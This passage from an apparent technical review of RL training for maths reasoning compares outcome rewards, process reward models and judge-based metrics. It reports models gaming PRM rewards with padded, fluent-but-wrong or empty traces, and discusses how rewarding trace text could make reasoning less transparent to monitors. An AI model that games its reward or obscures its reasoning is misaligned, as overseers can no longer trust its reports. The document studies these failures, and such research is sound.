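where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the weights are about +0.97 and −0.24, so sound traces become more common.

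Any trace with a right answer gets a weight of about +1.18 in this example, even if its reasoning is unsound. Unsound traces have a negative average weight only because most of them get wrong answers. At the start, 18 of every 42 passing traces, or 43%, are sound. If training scaled up all passing traces equally until none failed, the share of all traces that are sound would rise from 20% to 43%, but GRPO would then have no failures left to learn from.

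Wen and colleagues saw something like this plateau when they reproduced the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B. After 400 steps, nearly all answers to most training questions were correct, but the median share of correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. That share had risen during training, which equal scaling cannot explain. Sound methods probably carry over from one problem to another better than lucky ones.

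A 2025 preprint by Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to assess the soundness of each trace several times. By this measure, the trained model stayed well ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The difference was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. On training questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts, the share of sound reasoning also rose, though more slowly than accuracy.

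Two further results do not depend on the judge in the same way. In competitive programming, where it is hard to guess a program that passes the tests, an RLVR-trained model still outperformed the distilled model it started from on ordinary pass@K. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on traces from successive stages of RLVR, traces from later stages produced better models, even when the judge had found errors in those traces.

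Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges notice bad reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions to problems set in English, Turkish and Portuguese and changed one number in the middle of each solution, leaving the final answer alone. Three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, then assessed both versions:

| Judge | Accepts the original | Accepts the version with a wrong number |
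|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 90% | 92% |

Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. The two larger judges were much less likely to accept a trace with a wrong final answer, but the 8-billion-parameter judge still accepted most of them.

The test is harsh, since one altered number in a very long trace could look like a typing error. The judges must respond to something besides the answer, because CoT-Pass@K gives them only traces with correct answers and they still rejected many from older models. Pass@k exceeded CoT-Pass@K by an average of 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 generation but by only 4.1 points for current models, so for current models the measure adds little to a plain answer check.

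Other evidence on the original dispute is mixed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that valid reasoning supported most correct answers in a random sample of outputs, which weakens the claim that base models mostly guess. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made traces on GSM8K more coherent from step to step, but notes that a coherent trace can still be invalid. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

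Wen and colleagues mention that their results could also mean the model learned to write traces in which this particular judge finds no error. The judge played no part in the training, so the model was not directly rewarded for satisfying it. When a PRM supplies the reward, the model is directly rewarded for writing traces that the PRM scores highly.

### Fluent, padded and empty traces

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Such a small model would solve few AIME problems anyway, so the inflated scores matter more than the low accuracy. About 43% of the gain in score came from style and disappeared when the researchers had the traces rephrased.

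The kind of bad trace depended on the PRM. Training against the Skywork PRM produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against the Qwen PRM produced very short traces that avoided errors because they contained almost nothing. The scoring rules may explain part of this. Tiwari and colleagues used the Skywork PRM's score for the last step, so extra steps before it carried no penalty. For the Qwen PRM they used the lowest step score, which an extra step can lower but never raise.

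*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar failures. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained only on a supervised PRM's scores collapsed after about 30 iterations and gave empty or extremely short answers. When the PRM was trained on PRM800K traces with machine-made labels, the model instead put its whole solution into one long step. The model took much longer to exploit a PRM trained without any human labels.

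Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the product of its step scores. Among traces with wrong answers, those with high scores had more words and steps than those with low scores, although a product should penalise extra steps. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% with answer-only rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained the same way, the figures were 92.0% and 92.3%, so rewarding step scores does not always cause a large drop in accuracy.

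A PRM learns from ordinary traces, in which fluent, well-organised steps are often correct. Once a model is trained against the PRM, fluency is no longer a good sign of correctness, because the model can improve its style much faster than its mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM's scores barely fell when they paired a solution with an unrelated question. Retraining the PRM on the new traces can help, as it did for DeepSeek's proof verifier, but it takes extra compute.

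### PROGRS: comparing wrong traces with each other

Two methods from 2026 keep a fixed PRM and limit what its scores can do. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call theirs PROGRS. It works like this:

1. The model writes several traces for a problem. The answer check marks each right or wrong, and GRPO turns the marks into weights as usual.
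2. A PRM scores every step.
3. The method averages the scores in blocks of three steps and marks down any block in which they jump about. The average over the blocks is the trace's process score.
4. For each wrong-answer trace, it subtracts the average process score of all the wrong-answer traces for that problem. Right-answer traces keep their full process score.
5. It multiplies the result by a constant and adds it to the weight from the answer check.

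One example problem is to maximise (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. A trace assumes all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The argument reads well, so its process score is 0.736. Wrong-answer traces on this problem average 0.643, so the bonus is only 0.093. Wrong traces that score below the average get a penalty, so fluent writing cannot raise the reward for wrong traces as a group.

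Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with eight traces per problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 74.9%, against 68.4% for answer-only training with eight traces and 69.7% with sixteen. Accuracy fell to 67.8% without the subtraction in step 4, so adding raw process scores was slightly worse than using none. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS did better than an answer-only baseline on MATH-500 (81.5% against 77.3%) but worse on AMC 2023 (57.0% against 66.0%). These comparisons don't count the compute used to run the PRM.

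Their explanation for the benefit seems partly wrong. They argue that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. That would be true if the constant were subtracted from every trace, but subtracting it only from the wrong traces lowers the total probability of a wrong answer, which is probably why it helps.

### VeriGate: using step scores only when every answer is wrong

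GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all the traces fail. If each trace has a 5% chance of success, all eight in a group fail 66% of the time. Even after a full pass through the MATH training problems, Agrawal and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model got no right answers on 40% of them. VeriGate uses a PRM only in these cases:

1. The model writes eight traces for a problem, and the answer check marks them.
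2. If some are right and some wrong, training uses the ordinary GRPO weights and ignores the PRM.
3. If all are right, the PRM is again not used.
4. If all are wrong, the PRM scores every step, and each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in the trace.
5. The method subtracts the average of these sums over the whole group and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the weight for every token in the step.

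The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer check, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| PRM, product of step scores | 10.0% |
| The same PRM reward, only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step weights on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

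Restricting when the PRM counts made far more difference than changing how its scores were combined. VeriGate's lead over GRPO is modest. Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement of about 20%, but that is an average of relative gains. VeriGate's average accuracy was 3.0 points higher, mostly because it got about ten more answers right on AMC. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was 1.6 points.

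A second PRM, not used in training, also scored outputs on hard problems. The model trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.51 under the PRM it had trained against and 0.03 under the second. VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. The two models had almost the same accuracy, so the first model's high score reflected the scoring patterns of the PRM it had trained against.

VeriGate can still reward some padding. If step scores run from 0 to 1, the first step of a trace with ten mediocre steps at 0.5 gets a sum of 5.0, while the first step of a trace with four good steps at 0.9 gets only 3.6. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the sums for a problem equally has no effect, but their proof does not cover a trace that gains by being longer than the others.

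In both methods, the answer check sets the direction of training and the step scores refine it. PROGRS uses the step scores to adjust every weight, while VeriGate uses them to get some information from complete failures. Neither does much about traces that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. VeriGate treats them exactly as GRPO does, and PROGRS at most gives them a smaller bonus than sound traces. The rubric rewards of Mang and colleagues address that problem more directly. PROGRS and VeriGate also need an answer key, so they can't be used for proofs or open-ended questions, where step judgements would be most useful.

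### Should training reward what a trace says?

Supporters of step supervision expect it to keep reasoning readable, since people or models have to follow a step before they approve it. They can point to what happens when nothing in the reward concerns the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its traces:

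- **Causal importance.** They cut the trace off at each point and had the model answer immediately. If its probability for the final answer hardly changes as more of the trace is included, the trace has little influence on the answer.
- **Sufficiency.** They removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

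Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, the model did not need written reasoning, and training it to answer directly worked about as well. Its traces on those tasks often shrank to vague plans.

Yu and colleagues then added rewards for the two properties to the answer reward. Both properties improved, and accuracy matched that of ordinary RLVR. Fine-tuning on a small number of good traces before RLVR also helped. So, at least for small models on puzzles, rewarding only the answer does not guarantee an informative trace, and the reward can include the reasoning without lowering accuracy.

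The opposing view is that a trace is useful for oversight because training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. Once the reward depends on the text, training can raise the reward by improving the reasoning or only the text, and the judge has access only to the text. A trace might then reveal less about what the model is doing while looking better to its readers. A 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, names this danger in its title. In the PRM experiments, a simple case of this, the text came to satisfy the judge while the mathematics stayed wrong.

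The disagreement depends partly on what the reward measures. A step such as 48 − 12 = 36 is right or wrong however it is worded, and a mechanical check can often determine which. A reward for reasoning that sounds careful or well intentioned has no comparable test of correctness, so the objection applies to it much more strongly. Yu and colleagues' rewards fall in between. They measure whether the trace affects the answer and whether another model can use it, but a trace can be sufficient by their definition and still omit necessary steps.

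DeepSeek has trained models in both ways. R1-Zero's reward did not depend on the content of its reasoning, while DeepSeekMath-V2's was based on the written argument, because a proof has no separate final answer to check.
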